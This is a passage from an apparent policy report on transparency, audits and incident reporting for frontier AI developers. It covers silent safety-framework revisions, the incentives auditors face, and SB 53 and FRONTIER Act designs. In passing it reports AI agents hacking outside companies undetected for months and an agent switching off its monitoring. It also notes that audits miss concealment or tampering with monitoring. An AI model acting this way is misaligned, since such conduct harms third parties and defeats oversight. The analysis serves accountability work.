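Information generation means influencing which research is done and how, for instance by ordering only a superficial test. Information visibility means controlling who sees the results, both inside and outside the company. If only three engineers can read an alarming log, the executive who signs off the transparency report can truthfully deny knowing about it.

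Companies can also influence perceived credibility, which is how far other people trust the evidence. If an outside researcher gets past a model's safeguards, the developer might dismiss the attack as unrealistic without showing why. The last type is information acknowledgement, where a company avoids or limits acknowledging a risk. It might describe something as a possibility when its own model did it last month.

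Ezell and Bucknall's categories come from other industries, so they aren't evidence of how often AI developers do any of this, but they are useful for choosing remedies. If a company restricts the visibility of a result, an employee can still leak it, but leaks don't help when the company never ran the test. Ezell and Bucknall therefore list several kinds of remedy, including mandatory experiments, limits on confidentiality, changes to liability and protection for people who report risks.

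### Silent changes to safety frameworks

By rewriting its safety framework, a developer can change its promises in public without readers noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of this change developers disclose. The study collected the public versions of the frameworks of the 12 developers that published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, along with any statements each developer had made about its revisions.

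Seven of the 12 developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across these developers' 12 revisions, counting a commitment once for each revision it appeared in. A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence, who had to carry it out, or what the developer would disclose.

Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision. Suppose a developer cuts its tests from monthly to yearly. If it says that it now tests less often, it has announced the change. If it says only that it revised its testing commitments, it has partially announced the change, because readers know which commitments changed but not how. If it doesn't mention testing, the change is silent. The strict measure counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient measure doesn't.

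Developers gave some written account of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%.

| Developer and revision | Form of account | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
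| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them. The rates also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. It never identified some of the changes in that version, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

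Across all 12 revisions, developers weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed, or 75%. If the 173 commitments they added are also counted as changes, those 230 make up about 48% of the total. The study can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a developer may loosen one promise and add another, and counting them doesn't show which matters more.

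Developers were more often silent about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54), and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. Google DeepMind, for example, had illustrated one threshold with AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a reference to "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI made its commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary, and did not mention this in its 12-item list of changes.

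One would expect this from managers who care about reputation, but Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The staff who write these accounts may simply be more eager to describe the new measures they worked on.

Zhu, the study's only author, designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude language models did the first round of coding and the independent checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. No second person coded the changes. In one check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and found strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's own codes. Most of the disagreements were about whether a developer had fully or only partially announced a change. Only the strict rate depends on that distinction, so the lenient claim that about three in ten changes went unmentioned is safer than the strict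 claim that two-thirds did.

The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides a document. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has made a similar count for other regulated documents, so it isn't clear whether these rates are unusually high.

### Justifying a change and listing it

SB 53 requires a large developer to justify any material change to its framework, and the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to record how and why theirs changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy either rule with a general description. For example, it could write that it had made its testing commitments more flexible because evaluation methods were changing quickly, without disclosing that monthly tests had become yearly ones. A duty to list every material change would require the developer to disclose the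 less frequent testing.

The early evidence doesn't suggest that justifications have made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused. Longer accounts weren't clearly better either. Silence was lower where developers listed more separate items, but that pattern also comes from only eight revisions.

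Developers could list changes with little work, since they have both versions and software can mark the differences in a redline. Zhu tested this on one revision for which Anthropic had published a redline. The redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries missed two of them on the strict measure. But a redline gives a corrected comma the same prominence as a deleted safeguard. A developer should therefore publish a redline with a short list of which commitments became stronger or weaker, so that readers can check the list against the redline.

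Developers would also have to keep old versions available. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without a new version label, two of them with material changes. Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can see Anthropic's description of the changes but can't verify it.

A list can't stop a developer from weakening its commitments, and it may encourage managers to write fewer and vaguer ones so that they have less to report later. But readers would know when a commitment was weakened, and a developer that left the change off the list would find it harder to claim that it had only explained the revision in general terms.

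### What securities filings show

Publicly traded companies have a stronger duty to disclose than private ones. American law requires them to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Three studies suggest that these duties produce many warnings about AI but very few reports of actual harm.

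Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after. In 950 of these cases (50%), the company did not disclose the incident's type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. In 845 it disclosed the risk both before and after, and in 99 only after.

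The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the type of risk involved in the chatbot incident but not the type involved in the search changes. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose harms to other people mainly when those harms could cost the company money.

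Companies told investors about fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, and only about 1% led a company to revise its warning to refer to the incident. Some incidents were probably too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. General warnings became more common, and the share of incidents whose type of risk the warnings never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

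The matching was generous, because a broad sentence about AI errors could count as disclosure of a particular failure. The incidents came from databases that rely on press coverage, and language models did most of the coding. The study also excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't yet listed. A catastrophe might ruin a frontier developer, so Anthropic had a clearer reason to warn of one than it would have to mention harm to society that left its profits intact. But shareholders can't lose more than their investment, so even a warning about catastrophe covers only part of the damage.

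British annual reports show a similar gap between mentioning a risk and explaining it. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. In 2025 only 4.3% of reports had disclosures they classed as substantive, meaning the company explained how the harm could arise and gave concrete controls, systems or targets. They found only seven reports across all years that disclosed harm AI had already caused.

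The 4.3% figure may understate how much detail the reports give. Jaworski and Sutton graded each report by its most common type of passage, so a report with one detailed paragraph among several vague ones might not count as detailed. Most of the companies also use AI bought from others, so they may be vague because they know little about how it fails. Frontier developers build their own AI and don't have that excuse, but they have more to lose by giving details.

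American companies must also file an 8-K form soon after certain important events. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most reported commercial news such as partnerships and financial results, and safety risks rarely appeared. A language model classed about two-thirds of the filings as positive. Few came from the largest technology companies (Amazon filed 14 and Microsoft 10), so the findings mainly show how smaller companies use the form.

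Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add a disclosure item for AI incidents, modelled on its 2023 rule for cyberattacks, which requires companies to report material attacks within four business days. This would make it harder for managers to wait for a convenient moment. But companies would still report only what matters to investors, and a near miss that cost nothing might not qualify.

### Fines and personal signatures

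A penalty for false statements can deter a manager only if the manager expects to suffer from it. The California Legislature cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. The manager with $20 million of shares would lose only $200 in share value under the earlier maximum, and $20 under the final one. The fine would have to be $50 billion for that loss to match the $1 million gain from hiding the result, even if the state were certain to discover the lie. The embarrassment of a lawsuit and the risk of dismissal, which these figures leave out, probably deter managers more than the fine does.

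Larger fines would still not apply to most of the distortions described above. Google DeepMind's claim to have "sharpened" its capability levels, for example, would be hard to prove false, because some levels may have become clearer even though one no longer includes a number. SB 53 already gives cautious companies a reason to say less, and heavier penalties would strengthen it.

Personal certification puts the risk on the person who makes the decision. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company must sign its annual and quarterly reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. If an executive stands to gain $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, a personal penalty above $4 million would outweigh the gain. The company-wide fines in the state AI laws deter an individual far less.

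Anthropic's executives will now have to sign its periodic reports to investors. Their signatures won't cover the safety framework or transparency report as such, but legislators could require executives to certify those documents too. Certification would work best for facts, such as whether the list of framework changes is complete or whether the company has published every test result it promised. An executive who certified that the chance of catastrophe was low could rarely be proved wrong, and would have a strong incentive to word the claim cautiously.

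Certification can also reward ignorance, since an executive who never saw a result can't knowingly conceal it. Sarbanes-Oxley deals with this by making signatories confirm that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. An AI law would need a similar requirement, so that an executive was responsible for the system meant to deliver alarming findings. Even then, signatures might become a formality if managers below the executive approved whatever reached them and nobody outside the company checked a sample.

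### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees can reveal what managers have hidden if the evidence exists. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this protection as a way to enforce the law's transparency requirements. Publishing a claim that safety staff know to be false is riskier for a developer when those staff can report it to the attorney general.

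Critics say the law covers too few people. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition quite narrow. An engineer who maintains computer systems and notices that an agent has switched off its monitoring may not be covered. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill. National Law Review notes that an earlier bill had covered contractors and subcontractors. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law protects employees only in cases of serious harm or extreme risk.

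California's general whistleblowing law fills part of the gap. LawAI explains that it protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The engineer would be protected if they reported that the company had lied about catastrophic risk, because SB 53 makes such lies illegal. But the general law doesn't cover contractors, and it doesn't protect employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Frontier models face so few binding safety standards that one could be very dangerous without anyone having broken the law.

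The narrow definition is defensible because safety staff are the most likely to have evidence and understand it, and because a broader right to disclose might put trade secrets at risk. The risk to trade secrets is smaller when employees report to a public authority that can keep the information confidential. A better rule would protect anyone who works for the developer, including contractors, if they report to such an authority and have reasonable grounds for concern.

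Commentators also disagree about what an employee can recover. Tech Policy Press says the law doesn't provide compensatory or punitive damages and leaves its remedies unclear. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* says employees can seek damages for any harm suffered, court orders and legal fees. A court may take years to settle the question, and until then an employee deciding whether to risk a career can't be sure which remedies are available.

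Employees who own shares in the company would have a financial reason to stay silent even if they were fully compensated for retaliation. Someone with $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 if their report lowered the share price by 5%, and protection against dismissal doesn't cover that loss. A reward paid out of the company's fines could cover it, but California caps fines at $1 million per violation, so it would have little to share.

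## Whether auditors make disclosures more trustworthy

An auditor can check claims that readers can't check for themselves, without the company having to publish its secrets. The earlier example, in which outside checking more than doubled the value of a developer's risk estimate, assumed that the checker was honest and competent. But auditors have their own reasons to soften bad news, and in a short audit they may see too little of a company to catch a serious problem.

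### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Under this plan, the auditor and the company first agree on the scope. The auditor then gets access to non-public information, such as versions of the model without safeguards, training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and the documents behind release decisions. It runs its own tests, repeats some of the company's, and interviews staff to find out whether they follow the written procedures. Its report gives the scope, the conclusions, the reasons for them, how much confidence they deserve, and any fixes it recommends. The board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

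An auditor can also check the redactions in a published document. The evaluator METR read an unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits of a frontier developer.

Checking a claim is different from judging conduct against a standard. If a developer says it tests its models every month, an auditor can look for 12 sets of results a year. To judge whether monthly testing is enough, the auditor needs a standard. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it control the risk.

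A compliance review can favour the less careful company. Suppose one developer promises one test a year and runs two, while another promises twelve and runs ten. The first passes and the second fails, even though the second ran five times as many tests. Adequacy reviews avoid this problem but are harder to do consistently. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have policies of some kind. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

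An audit can also give a misleading picture of the company even when all its findings are correct. The auditor might approve the main public model while staff use a riskier one internally with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry out the same tasks in pieces when other software directs it. Strong safeguards on the public product do little good if someone can steal the model's weights from a poorly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

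### Levels of assurance

The plan grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At higher levels the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can establish | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the model's ordinary interface, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
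| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals; training and testing logs; interviews across the company | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results; whether the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and records; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
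| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; surprise inspections; checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

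Current audits are much better at catching mistakes than lies. At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on what the company says, and at AAL-2 it still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. A manager could probably hide a dangerous model at either level. To rule that out, auditors would have to account for all of the company's computing power. Even then, an employee could carry model weights out of the building on a USB stick.

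Money isn't the main obstacle for the largest developers, since several million dollars a year is negligible for a company the size of Anthropic. A small developer might struggle to pay even for AAL-1. Several contributors to the plan work for evaluators that would gain from more demand for audits, which is a reason for some caution about its general case for auditing. The description of the levels is easier to trust, because the contributors concede there how little current audits can rule out.

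### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose that an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. An adverse report carries a 60% chance of dismissal, so honesty costs the auditor

0.6 × 5 × $1 million = $3 million.

If a false clean report comes to light only 5% of the time, the auditor gains from writing one unless exposure would cost it more than

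$3 million / 0.05 = $60 million.

That figure covers everything an exposed auditor would lose, including fines, damages and future business. The table shows how it changes if somebody else assigns the auditor, which makes dismissal rare, or if frequent re-checks make exposure more likely.

| Arrangement | Chance of dismissal | Chance of exposure | Cost of honesty | Loss needed to deter a false report |
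|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the auditor | 60% | 5% | $3 million | $60 million |
| Developer chooses; frequent re-checks | 60% | 20% | $3 million | $15 million |
| Somebody else assigns the auditor | 5% | 5% | $0.25 million | $5 million |
| Somebody else assigns; frequent re-checks | 5% | 20% | $0.25 million | $1.25 million |

A rule that the fee can't depend on the result does little here, because the auditor is worried about next year's fee.

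Damage to the auditor's reputation could serve as the missing penalty if the auditor had enough other clients. An auditor with 12 more clients of the same size would lose $60 million in expected fees if they all left after a scandal. But few companies develop frontier models. An auditor with four other clients would lose only $20 million, and those clients may not want a strict auditor anyway. If an adverse report also gave each of the four a 10% chance of leaving, reporting honestly would cost the auditor another $2 million, and the penalty would have to rise to $100 million.

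Other professions limit how much of an auditor's fees may come from a single client, often to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could stay below such a limit, though work for smaller AI companies would help.

Lawsuits could also punish auditors for false reports, but many evaluators, such as METR with its few dozen staff, are too small to pay large damages. Auditors may also refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear that a developer will sue over an honest report that lowers its share price. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as the auditor and the developer don't both escape liability for the same harm.

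Developers also control evaluators' access to their models, whereas a company's accountants don't usually have to bargain for access to what they examine. Evaluators need early access to new models to do their work and keep their expertise current. Where audits are voluntary, a developer can punish a critical report by leaving the evaluator out of the next round. Non-profit evaluators funded by donations are less exposed to pressure over fees but still depend on the developer's goodwill. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure. Auditors could also adopt a practice from financial auditing and treat an unjustified refusal of access as a reason for an adverse finding.

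### The Gujarat experiment

Outsiders rarely know what an honest auditor would have reported, so it is hard to measure how much such incentives distort real audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on pollution auditors with the state regulator in Gujarat, India. They checked the auditors' reports by measuring the pollution again.

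Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

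The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations, puts the number randomly selected for the new system at 233. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
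- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, 29% of the audits reported a reading below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system closed 50% to 70% of that gap. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

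The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. More honest reports therefore led the plants to pollute less, probably because the regulator was reading the reports and could punish the plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. They also cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This finding supports the view that repeat business matters, though it comes from a different market.

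The experiment is the best evidence that changing who hires and checks an auditor can make audits more honest, but frontier AI differs in ways that would weaken the effect. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant against a numerical limit. A second AI auditor might find that the developer has updated the model, and could reasonably dispute many of the first auditor's conclusions because they would be judgements. Back-checks would work best on claims that are hard to dispute, such as a test score or whether a monitor was running on a given day. Random assignment is also harder with few auditors, because the same firm would keep returning to the same developer.

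### When independence makes guidance vaguer

Greater auditor independence may have a drawback. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) models an auditor who knows the right figure and can reject a manager's report but can't write it. The manager wants to report the highest figure the auditor will accept. Before the manager reports, the auditor can reveal the right figure or a range that contains it. A more independent auditor is more willing to reject a report, and so accepts only smaller errors.

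In an example with invented numbers, the right value of an asset is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the auditor accepts any report within 40 of it. If the auditor reveals that the value is 50, the manager reports 90. The auditor can do better by saying only whether the value is above or below 40. The manager then reports 80 if it is above and 40 if it is below, in each case the highest figure that the auditor is certain to accept. The auditor can't make the lower range wider without tempting the manager to risk a higher figure, since the manager has little to lose when the safe figure is low.

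If a more independent auditor accepts errors only up to 38, the safe figure for low values falls to 38, so the auditor has to shrink the lower range to 0–38 to prevent gambling. The upper range grows to 38–100, which contains most values. The manager now learns slightly less overall, because the auditor's message removes 71% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) instead of 72%. Matsuno finds that a more independent auditor can provide less information when managers have a strong incentive to exaggerate, but provides more in other cases.

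The model covers what the auditor tells the company, not what the public learns. This still matters for AI safety, because a developer needs to know what is wrong with an AI system to fix it. If an auditor reveals its exact test questions, the developer can train the system to pass them, but if it says only that the system failed, the developer may not know what to fix. An auditor can, however, describe a fault in detail while keeping its test questions secret. For that reason, and given how much more honest the auditors in Gujarat became, the possible loss of guidance is a weak argument against independence.

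The model is also a reason to be cautious about interpreting a long run of clean reports. More than 99% of American public companies get a clean opinion on their accounts, and Matsuno argues that this may be partly because guidance led managers to submit acceptable reports. If nearly every frontier developer passes its audits, outsiders won't know whether the companies fixed their problems first or the auditors would have passed them regardless.

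### Who pays, who sees the findings and who oversees the auditor

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act, according to National Law Review. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer still chooses the auditor, so the auditor in the worked example would face much the same temptation. National Law Review's account mentions no body that licenses auditors or repeats their work.

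Two California bills deal with the supply and conduct of auditors. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its 2025 version, would have let the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. Developers could have looked for the most lenient certifier, leaving the public with less reliable information and a weaker right to compensation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and let the public report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to trace and exclude bad auditors, but it doesn't change who pays them or give the public a right to read their findings.

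The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would replace much of the state legislation, includes two kinds of audit. It requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets unredacted documents and access to staff and systems.

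A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to weigh benefits such as medical discoveries against a small chance of mass death, a judgement that requires more than safety expertise. The verifier reports at least every six months, and within seven days if it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Commerce Department receives each report at the same time as the developer, which makes it harder for the developer to hide unfavourable findings. The public gets a redacted copy, and officials can challenge excessive redactions.

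The developer would still pick the verifier, but an official at the Commerce Department would license it and could order another assessment to try to reproduce its findings. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the bill doesn't require them to be random or routine. The official would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This gives verifiers a strong reason not to write a false clean report, but also a reason to list every conceivable problem, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

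Under the bill, liability would do almost nothing to deter misconduct by verifiers. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where a victim who suffered death or serious injury can show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Nobody could sue a verifier over property damage alone, even if it had lied. The immunity may persuade small organisations to assess dangerous models, but deterrence would then depend mostly on the threat of losing a licence. A verifier with five clients like the one in the worked example would lose $25 million in expected fees, less than half of the $60 million needed for deterrence.

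Some developers have promised to go further than an annual visit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who work inside a company could watch internal deployment and release decisions as they happen, and might find problems the company has missed. Freedman and Hadfield recount in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies, and that Anthropic discovered this only months later, when it went back through its records after OpenAI announced its own incident.

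Embedded evaluators work alongside the developer's staff every day and may come to share their point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors find it impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works. As long as embedding is voluntary, the developer can also limit what evaluators see or publish, or end the arrangement. Evaluators would be much more useful if they had the right to report serious concerns directly to a public authority.

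| Design | Who chooses and pays | Who sees the findings | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | State officials and the public, with redactions | No dedicated body in National Law Review's account |
| SB 813, 2025 version | Developer chooses whether to seek certification | Certifier and developer; the public would at least learn of a certificate used in court | State attorney general |
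| AB 1405 | Leaves payment as it is | Gives the public no general right to the findings | State register, with public complaints |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer; fee can't depend on the result | Officials and the public, with redactions | No licence required |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer chooses among licensed verifiers | Commerce Department in full; the public with redactions | Commerce Department; yearly report to Congress on the market |
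| Embedded evaluators | For the developer and evaluator to agree | For the developer and evaluator to agree | Nobody, unless a law provides for it |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers assigned the auditor; central pool paid | Regulator | Random back-checks |

None of the American designs copies the two features of the Gujarat system that most directly ended auditors' dependence on their clients: assignment by an outsider and payment from a central pool. A pool would be easy to set up. New York already charges large developers for a share of its regulator's costs, and a similar levy could pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This would work better for ordinary failures than for catastrophes, because an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit and some insurers already exclude harm from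 AI.

### Too few auditors and too much confidence

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. These organisations couldn't audit every frontier developer at the highest levels. The EU's Code of Practice allows for this shortage by requiring signatories to get an independent evaluation only if they can find a qualified evaluator.

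Freedman and Hadfield argue that talent is not the shortage, because evaluators, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise. They say the market instead lacks a system that requires and rewards independent checks. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes such a system, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Their argument is most convincing for security and compliance work, where established firms can adapt existing methods. It is less convincing for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, which few people know how to do.

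Strict rules on independence make the shortage of qualified auditors worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees contribute to narrow technical tasks if they disclose their interests. Training academic researchers as auditors would add people with fewer ties to the industry.

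The timing of a mandate matters because auditors will cut corners if a law demands more audits than qualified people can do. Illinois has fixed a starting date regardless of how many auditors exist by then. The FRONTIER Act's mandate would start a year after the government licenses the first verifier with room for a client. It would then apply to every very large developer, even if that verifier had room for only one of them.

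A poor audit can be worse than none if people trust it too much. Suppose that 20% of developers have a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit finds 30% of those flaws, which the developers then fix. The share with a flaw falls from 20% to 14%. Among developers with a clean report, the share is 14 out of 94, or about 15%, so a clean report is only mildly reassuring. If customers took it as proof of safety and used the models twice as much, the expected harm would rise by 40%, because 14% × 2 is 28%, compared with 20% without audits. On these figures, audits do more harm than good if they increase use by more than about 43%.

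The public has long misread a financial auditor's clean opinion as ruling out fraud. A published summary of an AI audit should therefore state the level of assurance at the top and list what the auditor didn't examine. It should also name the model version the auditor tested and the changes that would invalidate the conclusions, because a developer can replace that version long before the next annual report.

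## Reporting safety incidents and near misses

Governments rely on incident reports for emergencies that can't wait for an annual audit, such as an AI agent attacking a company's systems. A developer that discovers a serious incident has to tell an authority, usually within days. But when OpenAI's agents attacked three outside organisations between May and July 2026, no law clearly required the company to report any of the attacks. OpenAI did report the July attack, on Hugging Face, to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. It didn't report the May attack, and it hasn't said whether it reported the June one.

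### From detection to report

An incident can't be reported until someone notices it, and the developer isn't always the first to do so. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an intruder had broken into its systems, but OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim doesn't notice either, an attack can stay hidden for much longer. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances undetected for months.

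The developer then decides whether the event meets the legal definition. Its technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response to an incident, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The people who classify an event therefore probably include some whose job is to limit the company's legal exposure. Members of the public can also send reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they rarely see what happens inside a developer.

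California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

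The incident report required by SB 53 can be very short. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. It may amend the report later but doesn't have to, so three sentences describing an escaped agent could satisfy the reporting rule. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't authorize the Office of Emergency Services to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the public gets only a yearly summary of all the reports together.

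| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Follows California's template, with the same definition of catastrophic risk | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
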